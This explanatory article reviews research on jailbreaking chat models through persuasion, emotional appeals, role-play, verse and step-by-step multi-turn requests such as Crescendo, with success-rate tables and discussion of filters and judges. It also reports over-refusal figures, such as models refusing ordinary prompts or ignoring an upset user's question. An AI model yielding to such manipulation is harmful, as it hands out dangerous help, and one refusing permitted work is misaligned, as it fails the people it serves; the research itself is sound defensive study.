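# Jailbreaks by persuasion, role-play and verse: why they work on safety-trained chat models and why fixes lag

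## How chat models are trained to refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

Chat models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer written messages in ordinary language. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as violent crime or making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks require specialist software to produce, but many require only a change of wording, such as an emotional appeal, a series of small steps, a story or a poem.

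A chat model may decline a plain request for help with a violent crime, then answer when the user gives the same request to a character in a scene. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with 24 requests about violent crime. (MLCommons is a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems.) The plain requests drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time, or three times in 192. When the researchers rewrote the requests using eleven known jailbreak techniques, including role-play, the rate rose to 16.67%, or about one in six.

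Finished products can fail in a similar way. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the attack plans produced in these covert tests as "viable". According to the commentator Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), all four chatbots refused at first.

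### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous body of human text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting network can continue almost any text in almost any voice, whether a recipe, a threat or a sonnet, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or to decline them. Developers may filter some harmful material out of the training text, but much of what a person could misuse is also ordinary chemistry, medicine or programming.

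The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, using many examples of a request paired with a good answer. From these, the model learns to answer a request instead of merely continuing its text. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

Safety training follows, though in practice it overlaps with the stage before. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) also lists direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons themselves, without a second model. Feedback can also come from a language model that compares answers against a written set of principles and does much of the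 marking that people would otherwise do. With either source of feedback, training usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, so helping and refusing can become competing objectives.

Developers have also changed what they consider a good answer to a dangerous request. OpenAI gave its o3 model refusal training, which teaches a choice between complying and declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that GPT-5 Thinking instead received "safe-completion" training, which is based on the safety of what the model writes. A model with the newer training may answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest. This makes jailbreaks harder to count, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be safe.

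### Refusal is a habit, not a rule

Safety training repeatedly exposes a chat model to harmful requests paired with refusals, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of that kind of request. The model does not check each request against a list of forbidden topics.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how each training pair raises the probability of refusal, both for its own request and for other requests that the model represents in a similar way. Safety training depends on this effect, since nobody can write an example for every harmful request. The same effect also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In the early and middle phases of the training runs that the paper analyses, the probability of refusal for entirely normal prompts reached about 10%. If a harmful request arrives in a form far from the training examples,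 the model may understand it perfectly well but not refuse it, a failure that researchers call mismatched generalization.

Arditi and colleagues identified a "direction" that mediates refusal in several model families, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) summarises. A direction is a pattern in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Strengthening this pattern makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Refusal also depends on how far the model has got in its response. A model generates its answer one piece at a time, and ordinary safety training mostly teaches it to refuse at the start. Decoupled Refusal Training, which the paper also describes, tries to correct this by teaching models to switch to a refusal later in the response too.

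### The layers around the model

Chat apps combine a model with other safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. A safety classifier is either a separate model or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. It can block an input before the model answers or an output before the user sees it. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to another model, Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

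At the last layer, a provider can look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, then restrict or close the accounts involved. This can catch misuse that no single message reveals. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern romance scams and covert influence operations, where one message alone may look like ordinary writing help.

These layers change what counts as a successful attack. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter, and the response is still harmful. PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded on 94% of harmful requests against Mistral-7B, an open model from 2024, with no filters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, missed only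 9% of the same attack's attempts at both the input and the output stage. Mistral-7B is small and was weakly defended even for its time, so these figures are no guide to current products, but they show how much a test of the model alone can overstate an attack's success against the full system.

Many published tests leave out at least some of the safeguards around a model. Researchers usually send their prompts through a programming interface, which lets software query a model without the chat app. Some providers run classifiers there too, but others leave filtering to the customer. In that case, a test misses any filter that exists only in the app, along with the app's standing instructions to the model. Tests are most likely to miss account enforcement, because it may take days and a test can be over in an afternoon. Some tests also run under an agreement that exempts them from enforcement.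 Open-weight models may have no surrounding safeguards at all. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and they expect products with guardrails to resist jailbreaks better.

### Saying what was broken, and how often

In the narrow sense, a "jailbreak" defeats the model's safety training. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. A prompt can be a jailbreak in the narrow sense and still fail against the product if an output classifier blocks the answer.

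Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a minor jailbreak, which unlocks only things that the classifiers block out of caution. An attack can be single-turn, contained in one message, or multi-turn, spread over several messages of a conversation.

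The standard measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses to the attack prompts

The rate of unsafe responses under attack means little without the baseline, which is the rate for the same requests without the persuasion, story or style. Maple and colleagues tested eight models and found similar rates under attack for prompts about violent crime (16.67%) and prompts for sexual content (17.67%). But the baselines were 1.56% and 20.31%, so the attacks added 15 percentage points for violent crime and nothing for sexual content, where the models gave slightly fewer unsafe responses under attack.

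Researchers also define success differently. Some count any response that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and some require an answer that would serve the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, and they give these differing definitions as one reason. Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once about 65% of the time.

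In their own benchmark, Maple and colleagues give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is still unsafe.

### Who decides that a response is unsafe

Researchers usually use another language model to grade responses as safe or unsafe, because a benchmark can produce thousands of them, too many for people to read carefully. This model, called a judge, receives both the request and the response. It may be a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with grading instructions.

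The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 responses, about 45% of which human annotators had labelled harmful. Based on Gao's accuracy figures, a classifier trained for the task would have marked about 53% of the responses as harmful, and three general chat models would have marked about 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao then added a single sentence of refusal before responses that the chat models had correctly marked as harmful, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts to safe.

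All three chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the worst of these numbers probably don't carry over to the judges in the best current work. But a more elaborate judge, a chain of several models used by Maple and colleagues, also made many errors. Measured against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark itself, because a judge with them would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses as unsafe, and the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. Presumably the judge is more accurate on plain refusals than on the harder cases in the human-labelled set. Its error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and small differences between attack success rates deserve little weight.

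### Four families that need only words

Four families of jailbreak rely on ordinary language:

- **Persuasion:** the user gives the model a reason to help, such as distress, urgency or a claim of authority.
- **Step-by-step requests:** the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages.
- **Role-play:** the user asks the model to play a character, or to write a story in which the harmful content has a place.
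- **Unusual style:** the user keeps the request and changes the manner of it, for instance by putting it into verse.

Role-play and style can look alike, since a poem may also tell a story. *Say It Differently* (2025) defines a change of style as a surface change that keeps the meaning and narrative structure, whereas role-play gives the model a new identity or set of values. In practice, attackers often combine techniques. When Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 1,364 adversarial conversations by technique, most needed more than one label.

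Attacks by optimized strings work differently. The attacker adds a string of characters to a harmful request, and a program uses the model's parameters to calculate which replacements would make a compliant answer more likely. The program swaps them in and repeats, often until the string looks like gibberish. Xin and colleagues give GCG, a method from 2023, as the standard example. Finding such a string takes programming skill, computing hardware and access to a model's parameters, but a finished string sometimes works on other models, and then anyone can paste it in. Automated attacks can also use ordinary language, since programs such as PAIR now write readable prompts.

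A person needs none of this equipment to write a plea or a poem. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, mostly in Italian. Ready-made optimized strings did best, succeeding in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%). Role-play and persuasion only required students to type. Conversations with role-play or fiction succeeded 15.1% of the time and those with persuasion 14.4%, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. The students were taking a course on AI and robotics, so they were not a random sample of the public, and some of their tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word, had little to do with harm.

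## Emotional appeals and other persuasion

The best-known emotional jailbreak is the "grandma exploit" of 2023. The user tells the model about a late grandmother and asks it to speak as she did about a subject it would normally refuse to discuss. A Reddit user shared a conversation in which this got a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. Because the prompt combines grief with role-play, its success does not show which of the two made the model comply.

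In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) classed it as an emotional appeal and asked which other kinds of human persuasion work on chat models. They compiled 40 techniques from research in psychology, marketing and related fields, and grouped them into 13 strategies. Only three of the 40 come under emotion: positive appeals, negative appeals and storytelling. The others include citing evidence, offering favours, making threats and lying.

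To test the techniques at scale, Zeng and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using a given technique. They then sent 33,600 rewrites to the standard GPT-3.5, which blocked all the plain versions. Logical appeals and claims of authority were among the most effective, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of harm, while threats were generally weak. Results also varied by subject, with negative emotional appeals working better for political campaigning than for unauthorised legal advice, and logical appeals working better for legal advice.

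In a second experiment, the researchers worked through all 40 techniques up to ten times for each of 50 harmful requests, and counted a success if any prompt drew a fully harmful answer. The attack succeeded on at least 92% of requests against Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But it had up to 400 attempts at each request, so this figure is a poor guide to the chance that a single plea works. The attack never succeeded against Claude 1 or Claude 2 in up to three rounds. All five models date from 2023, so these results are out of date.

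The method also has a problem, because a persuasive rewrite can soften the request itself. One emotional appeal printed by Zeng and colleagues dwells on the victims of a weapon, then asks for a high-level explanation instead of instructions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases without any persuasion, though none of these requests came from the most harmful group in Jordan's collection. A fair test of persuasion therefore needs a control prompt that asks for exactly the same thing as the persuasive one.

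### Seven principles, three reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues used controls of this kind in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are among their makers' smaller models.

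In every conversation, the user asked how to synthesise one of six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. The researchers took seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle they wrote two prompts, one that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all.

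Across all of these, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The results by principle were:

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With persuasion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Commitment | The model first answers a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | +36 |
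| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Unity | A relative asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | +22 |

Each of the three models complied more often under each of the seven principles, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Some increases were far larger than the average. Penn Today reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rate for one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister instead of a stranger.

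The researchers graded each response as a refusal, a partial answer that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, or a full answer. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the overall compliance rates include partial answers, so the share of usable instructions was presumably lower than 51.3%. A language model did the grading, and its grades had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two human raters on a sample of 70 conversations. That is good agreement for this kind of work, and grading errors seem unlikely to explain an effect of 16 points across so many conversations.

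### What the 16 points measure

The researchers ran a pilot on every candidate substance and kept only those for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes sense for detecting an effect, since a model that already complies every time cannot comply more often. But it means that the 16-point lift applies to borderline requests. If a model always refuses to help with a mass-casualty weapon, the study gives no reason to think that praise or a deadline would raise its compliance rate by 16 points.

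Compliance with the control prompts also varied widely, from 19% to 57%, although they all asked the same kind of question about the same six substances. That 38-point spread is slightly larger than the biggest effect of any principle. Judging from the published example, the control for commitment was just the question itself, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. The authority, liking (flattery), reciprocity and unity prompts all had lower compliance rates than that, even with the persuasion included. Something in their scene-setting or opening remarks seems to have made the models more cautious.

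The study gives good evidence that a social cue makes a difference when everything else stays the same, but much weaker evidence that persuasion is worth trying for someone with a borderline request. Commitment and social proof are the clearest exceptions, at 83% and 76%. Commitment needs an earlier exchange, and why a small agreement leads to a larger one belongs in the discussion of requests that grow step by step.

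Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles, because the effects varied a lot with the exact wording. They also had to adapt their wording to newer models. In Dolan's interview, two of the researchers say that obvious time pressure no longer worked, so they had to make it less conspicuous. The 16 points therefore come from prompts that experts had worked on. An ordinary user's first attempt might do worse, and a determined attacker with time to experiment might do better.

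An independent test of the same seven principles gives another reason not to rank them. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied them to 520 harmful requests and six open models. Authority was the strongest principle against Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the weakest against Llama 3. Reciprocity was the weakest against the other five models, which is the closest the results come to a general pattern. Overall success rates rose steeply, for example from 0.8% to 29.4% for Phi-4, but these figures overstate the effect of persuasion. Each plain request got one attempt, while the persuasive version got seven, one per principle, and counted as a success if any of them worked.

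### The earlier pilot

The PNAS study followed a pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), that drew wide attention for its larger effect. The pilot tested the same seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that does not reason before answering. In 28,000 conversations, the user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied with 33% of the control prompts and 72% of the persuasive ones.

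Persuasion's measured effect fell from 39 points to 16 in a year, but the two studies differ too much to conclude that persuasion lost more than half its power. The researchers describe reasoning models as more resistant, but they also note that one of the pilot's requests, for an insult, was easier because an insult does little harm. The scoring also changed from a yes-or-no verdict to three grades. The similar baselines, 33% and 35%, make the studies look more comparable than they are, because the PNAS baseline depended on which substances the researchers chose to keep.

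The pilot shows how much the choice of request matters. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs to the GPT-4o mini tests, the average increase in compliance fell to 28 percentage points. In a small follow-up with GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases. In the rest, the model was already refusing or complying nearly every time.

Wording mattered even more. For the drug request in the pilot, compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Praise had no effect on that request, but only because compliance with its control prompt was already 99.9%. When a model is this sensitive to incidental wording, almost any difference between two prompts could produce a large difference in compliance, and a carefully matched control only partly solves the problem.

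### Pleading, distress and urgency

None of the seven principles is a plea from someone in distress, which is what "emotional appeal" usually means. Praise is perhaps the closest, and it added only seven points in the PNAS study. Urgency was tested more directly, since the scarcity prompts relied on time pressure, but they added only nine points and needed a disguise. The evidence on distress itself is limited and mixed.

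In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of emotional appeals. They took 512 harmful and harmless requests from existing benchmarks and added a first-person statement of distress before each, leaving the request unchanged. They then compared the two versions on half of the set. Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the harmful requests in either version. Qwen3-8B answered none of the harmful requests without the added statement and about 0.5% of those with it.

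Distress had a larger effect on harmless requests. The share that got no real answer rose from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama and from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen. In the example that Miao and colleagues print, the model offers reassurance and ignores the question. For Qwen at least, expressing distress barely helped an attacker, but it made the model considerably more likely to leave an upset person's ordinary question unanswered.

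This result does not settle whether pleading works. Both models refused every plain harmful request, so the test did not cover the borderline requests where Meincke and colleagues found their effect. A statement of distress also differs from a plea, because it does not suggest that answering would relieve the distress. The grandmother appeal combines the two. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work, FreakOut-LLM, in which placing stressful material before a harmful request increased compliance.

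In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a direction inside three small open models that corresponds to emotional arousal, meaning how agitated or calm a text is. Strengthening it made the models refuse less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Yet two of the three were the same Llama and Qwen models that refused more harmless requests when the user was upset. Distress is unpleasant as well as agitated, which may explain some of the difference, but evidently one cannot predict the effect of an upset message by adjusting a model's internals.

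Older work on tone suggests that hurrying a model can backfire. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier for false social media posts about health and science. GPT-3.5 complied with 77% of neutral requests, 94% of polite ones and 28% of curt ones, in which the user had no time to waste. The curt wording was both rude and urgent, so either could explain the drop. GPT-3.5's results are also somewhat circular, because the researchers had asked it to write one version of the request that was likely to succeed and one that was not. The difference almost vanished when the standing instructions described GPT-3.5 as a "helpful assistant", with success rates between 94% and 96% for all three tones.

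A speaker can change the emotion in a request without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that models accepting spoken requests gave more unsafe responses to some emotions than to others. The risk was often greatest when the emotion was moderate rather than strong.

None of these studies tests current models on borderline requests by comparing a plea from someone in distress with a calm request for the same thing. Until someone does, the fame of the grandmother appeal is weak evidence that emotion is a powerful jailbreak.

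### Persuasion in other languages

Most of this research uses English. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi as well. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful requests using each of six techniques from Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, none of which is an emotional appeal, and then machine-translated the results. They tested five open models, most of them small.

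Across the four Indian languages, appeals to authority had the highest average success rate, at 70.5%, followed by logical appeals at 69.1%. Confirmation bias, in which the user states a belief and invites the model to agree, had the lowest, at 57.3%. The other three techniques fell between 64.8% and 67.6%, so the differences near the top were small. In English, misrepresentation, which disguises the purpose of a request, had the highest success rate, at 73.8%, while appeals to authority succeeded only 64.6% of the time. Confirmation bias was the only technique with the same rank in all five languages, and it was last in each.

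These rates are high partly because the models are weakly defended. Mondal and colleagues also tested three of them on the plain requests in the Indian languages. The persuasive rewrites added an average of 39.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 31.6 for Gemma 3 4B, but only 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, which already complied with many plain requests. As in Zeng and colleagues' study, some of the gain may have come from the rewrites softening the requests rather than from persuasion.

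Success rates also differed by language, but a low rate did not necessarily mean better safety. Punjabi had the lowest average, and the researchers suspect that some models write it badly and so produce less usable answers. In one test with Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2% when they told the model to reply in English.

### Why would a model respond to social pressure?

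Meincke and colleagues offer a two-part explanation, which they present as the most plausible account but not an established one. The first part is that the human text used in pretraining contains countless cases in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep commitments and make exceptions for family. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn that certain social cues tend to come before agreement. Zeng and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2024, when they pointed out how much persuasive writing the training data contains.

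Second, human feedback may strengthen the same habits, because the people who compare answers tend to prefer polite and cooperative ones. That preference would also add weight to helpfulness, one of the two competing objectives.

The hypothesis fits the main result, since all seven principles had the predicted effect on models from three companies. In Dolan's interview, the researchers add that a model is more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs makes no difference. One would expect this if the habit came from human text. It does not fit the pilot very neatly, though, in which Meincke and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what share of other language models had agreed to insult the user. Raising that share increased compliance from 90% to 96%, a small but statistically significant change.

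A direct test would train similar models on different text, or with different feedback, and compare their responses to pressure. None of the work covered here does this, and the same results could have other explanations. Some social cues carry information. If other students commonly ask a question, it may be part of ordinary coursework. A model may comply because of that inference, perhaps a poor one, rather than because of social pressure. Sun and colleagues propose that emotional wording works because words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", have a different emotional charge from words typical of agreement, so a change in emotional tone makes one set more likely than the other.

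The resemblance to people also has limits. According to the pilot, the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times larger than is typical in social science experiments. At least one classic technique does not carry over reliably to models. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one, which people are more likely to grant as a result. Jordan tried this on nine models, asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 agreed to the smaller request 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. But the technique lowered compliance by 23 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.5 for GPT-5.6 sol.

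Jordan's nine models included the three from the PNAS study. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 16 points less often after the larger request, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. All three had responded to all seven of Cialdini's principles, but they did not respond to the larger request as people do. If models learn human habits from text, they either don't learn all of them or lose some in later training.

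It is also unclear how much reasoning protects a model. Meincke and colleagues argue that susceptibility to persuasion lies deeper than explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on. But they did not run the same models with reasoning switched off, so they could not measure how much it helped. Their observations suggest that reasoning sometimes helps. One model's reasoning trace included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". In the interview, two of the researchers say that newer models tend to do the opposite of what the user wants when they detect a tactic, and "compliance rates plummet".

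## Requests that grow step by step

In Meincke and colleagues' tests of persuasion, models complied far more often after they had answered a milder request. A multi-turn jailbreak can repeat this step many times. The user starts with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more in each message.

This works partly because a chat model generates each answer as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. If those answers already cover the subject in some detail, a slightly more detailed one follows naturally, and a refusal would break the pattern. The user can also refer back to something the model wrote without naming it, so the harmful aim may never appear in any single message. *MultiBreak* (2026) describes prompts that look benign on their own but become effective attacks inside a conversation.

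Three Microsoft researchers named one attack of this kind Crescendo. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), they tested how much the earlier messages matter, using a three-message conversation meant to get Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". The final request had an estimated success rate of 99.9% after both earlier messages, and 17.3% without the first. The rate fell below 1% when the researchers kept both messages but named the word in the final request instead of referring back to it.

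Much of the effect came from the model's own answers. When the researchers restored its last answer one sentence at a time, compliance became more likely with each addition, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. Compliance still became near-certain when they removed the most influential sentence, so the effect seems to come from the accumulated text rather than a particular phrase. This was one conversation about one swear word, but it suggests why a small agreement can lead to a larger one. Psychologists call the same effect in people "foot-in-the-door" and often explain it by a wish to be consistent. In a model, continuing the existing text may produce much the same result without any such wish.

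### A filter that reads one message at a time

Suppose a safety classifier scores each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful) and blocks anything above 0.5. One user asks for something dangerous in a single message, which scores 0.9 and is blocked. Another user spreads the same request over eight messages, whose scores rise from 0.10 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05, so the classifier blocks none of them.

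Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop the last three messages. It would also block every harmless message that scores above 0.3, and the attacker could respond by taking smaller steps.

Adding up the scores creates a different problem, because any limit on the total will stop a harmless conversation that goes on long enough. The eight messages total 2.2, so a limit of 1.5 would stop that conversation at the seventh. But sixteen harmless messages scoring 0.1 each total 1.6, so the filter would stop that conversation too.

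A better filter reads the whole conversation and scores the messages together. It might give the eight messages 0.9, the same as the direct request, and block them. However, a student or a novelist may ask similar questions in a similar order. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a gradual attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless conversations, about 111 for every attack it caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer check, but probably not if it ends the conversation.

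Models can be overcautious in long tasks too. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of only 4% but an over-refusal rate of 17%.

The toy example leaves out the output filter. Filtering is easier in one respect, because the harmful material has to appear in an answer, however gradually the user got there. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini chat service, the model wrote the forbidden text for all ten tasks, but an output filter caught two of the answers.

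Even a filter that reads whole conversations can miss an attack. *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), describes attackers who split a harmful aim across separate conversations and combine the answers afterwards. Each conversation may look harmless, so a provider could recognise the aim only by linking them.

### The 2024 studies

Russinovich and colleagues also automated Crescendo. Their program used GPT-4 to write each message based on the target's last answer, for up to ten rounds. If the target refused, the program deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried another, up to ten times. Deleting it presumably helped, since a refusal left in the conversation would also become context for later answers.

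The program made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one attempt succeeded for 98% of the requests to GPT-4 and for all requests to Gemini Pro. The best of the four rival attacks averaged 40.0% against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro. Both models are now long out of date.

Later that year, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, studied whether defences that stop automated single-turn attacks also stop people. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reports their tests of four research defences, including Decoupled Refusal Training, on the small open model Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 requests, up to three experienced testers had up to 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer. Reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier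 then checked the apparent successes.

Against three of the defences, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined, even though the combined figure counted a success if any of the six worked. Against the fourth defence, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. That defence's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but under different test conditions.

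Of the testers' successes, 91.62% took more than one message, but the gradual steps may not have caused them. The testers were also more skilled and flexible than the programs, and they used other tactics, such as disguising harmful words with symbols. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. The study is good evidence that a defence that stops most automated single-turn attacks may still fail against a person in a chat, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra messages.

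*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two automated results. In earlier work, circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, had cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against this defence 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, and the researchers found that their automated scorer did not always match their definition of success. Even so, scoring errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

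### Cisco's tests of commercial models

In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported the test, based on a Wall Street Journal story. Cisco does not seem to have published a separate report with the number of trials, so the test shows that this method can work but not how often.

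The article's headline also mentions success rates of up to 88%. That matches the highest result in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May that covered many kinds of harm. The figure is probably not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

For the May report, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, spread over 1,456 conversations. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. These are some of the results, rounded to whole numbers:

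| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% | −34 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |

A low attack success rate on single-turn prompts did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost equal single-turn rates, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. The three Nova models did much better in the multi-turn test, which suggests that more turns don't always make a model easier to break. By contrast, an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, covered in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously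 vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, found that multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones.

The two Grok rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off, a comparison missing from Meincke and colleagues' work on persuasion. Turning reasoning on cut the success of multi-turn attacks by about half and that of single-turn attacks by less than a third. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests reasoning can help a good deal against an attacker who keeps adapting.

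The report has less evidence about gradual requests in particular. Its multi-turn attacks used several strategies, including role-play and reframing a request after a refusal. Of the five main strategies, Crescendo had the lowest success rate, at 20.04%, and role-play the highest, at 29.89%. Many of the single-turn prompts also used tricks, such as impersonation. The difference column therefore compares two collections of attacks and does not measure the effect of spreading the same request over more messages.

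The absolute rates also need care, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product, and Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. According to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*, the report encourages companies to put more effort into monitoring and external guardrails rather than rely solely on a model's own safety. That advice may well be right, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems.

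### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The statement was about users in crisis rather than attackers. OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages.

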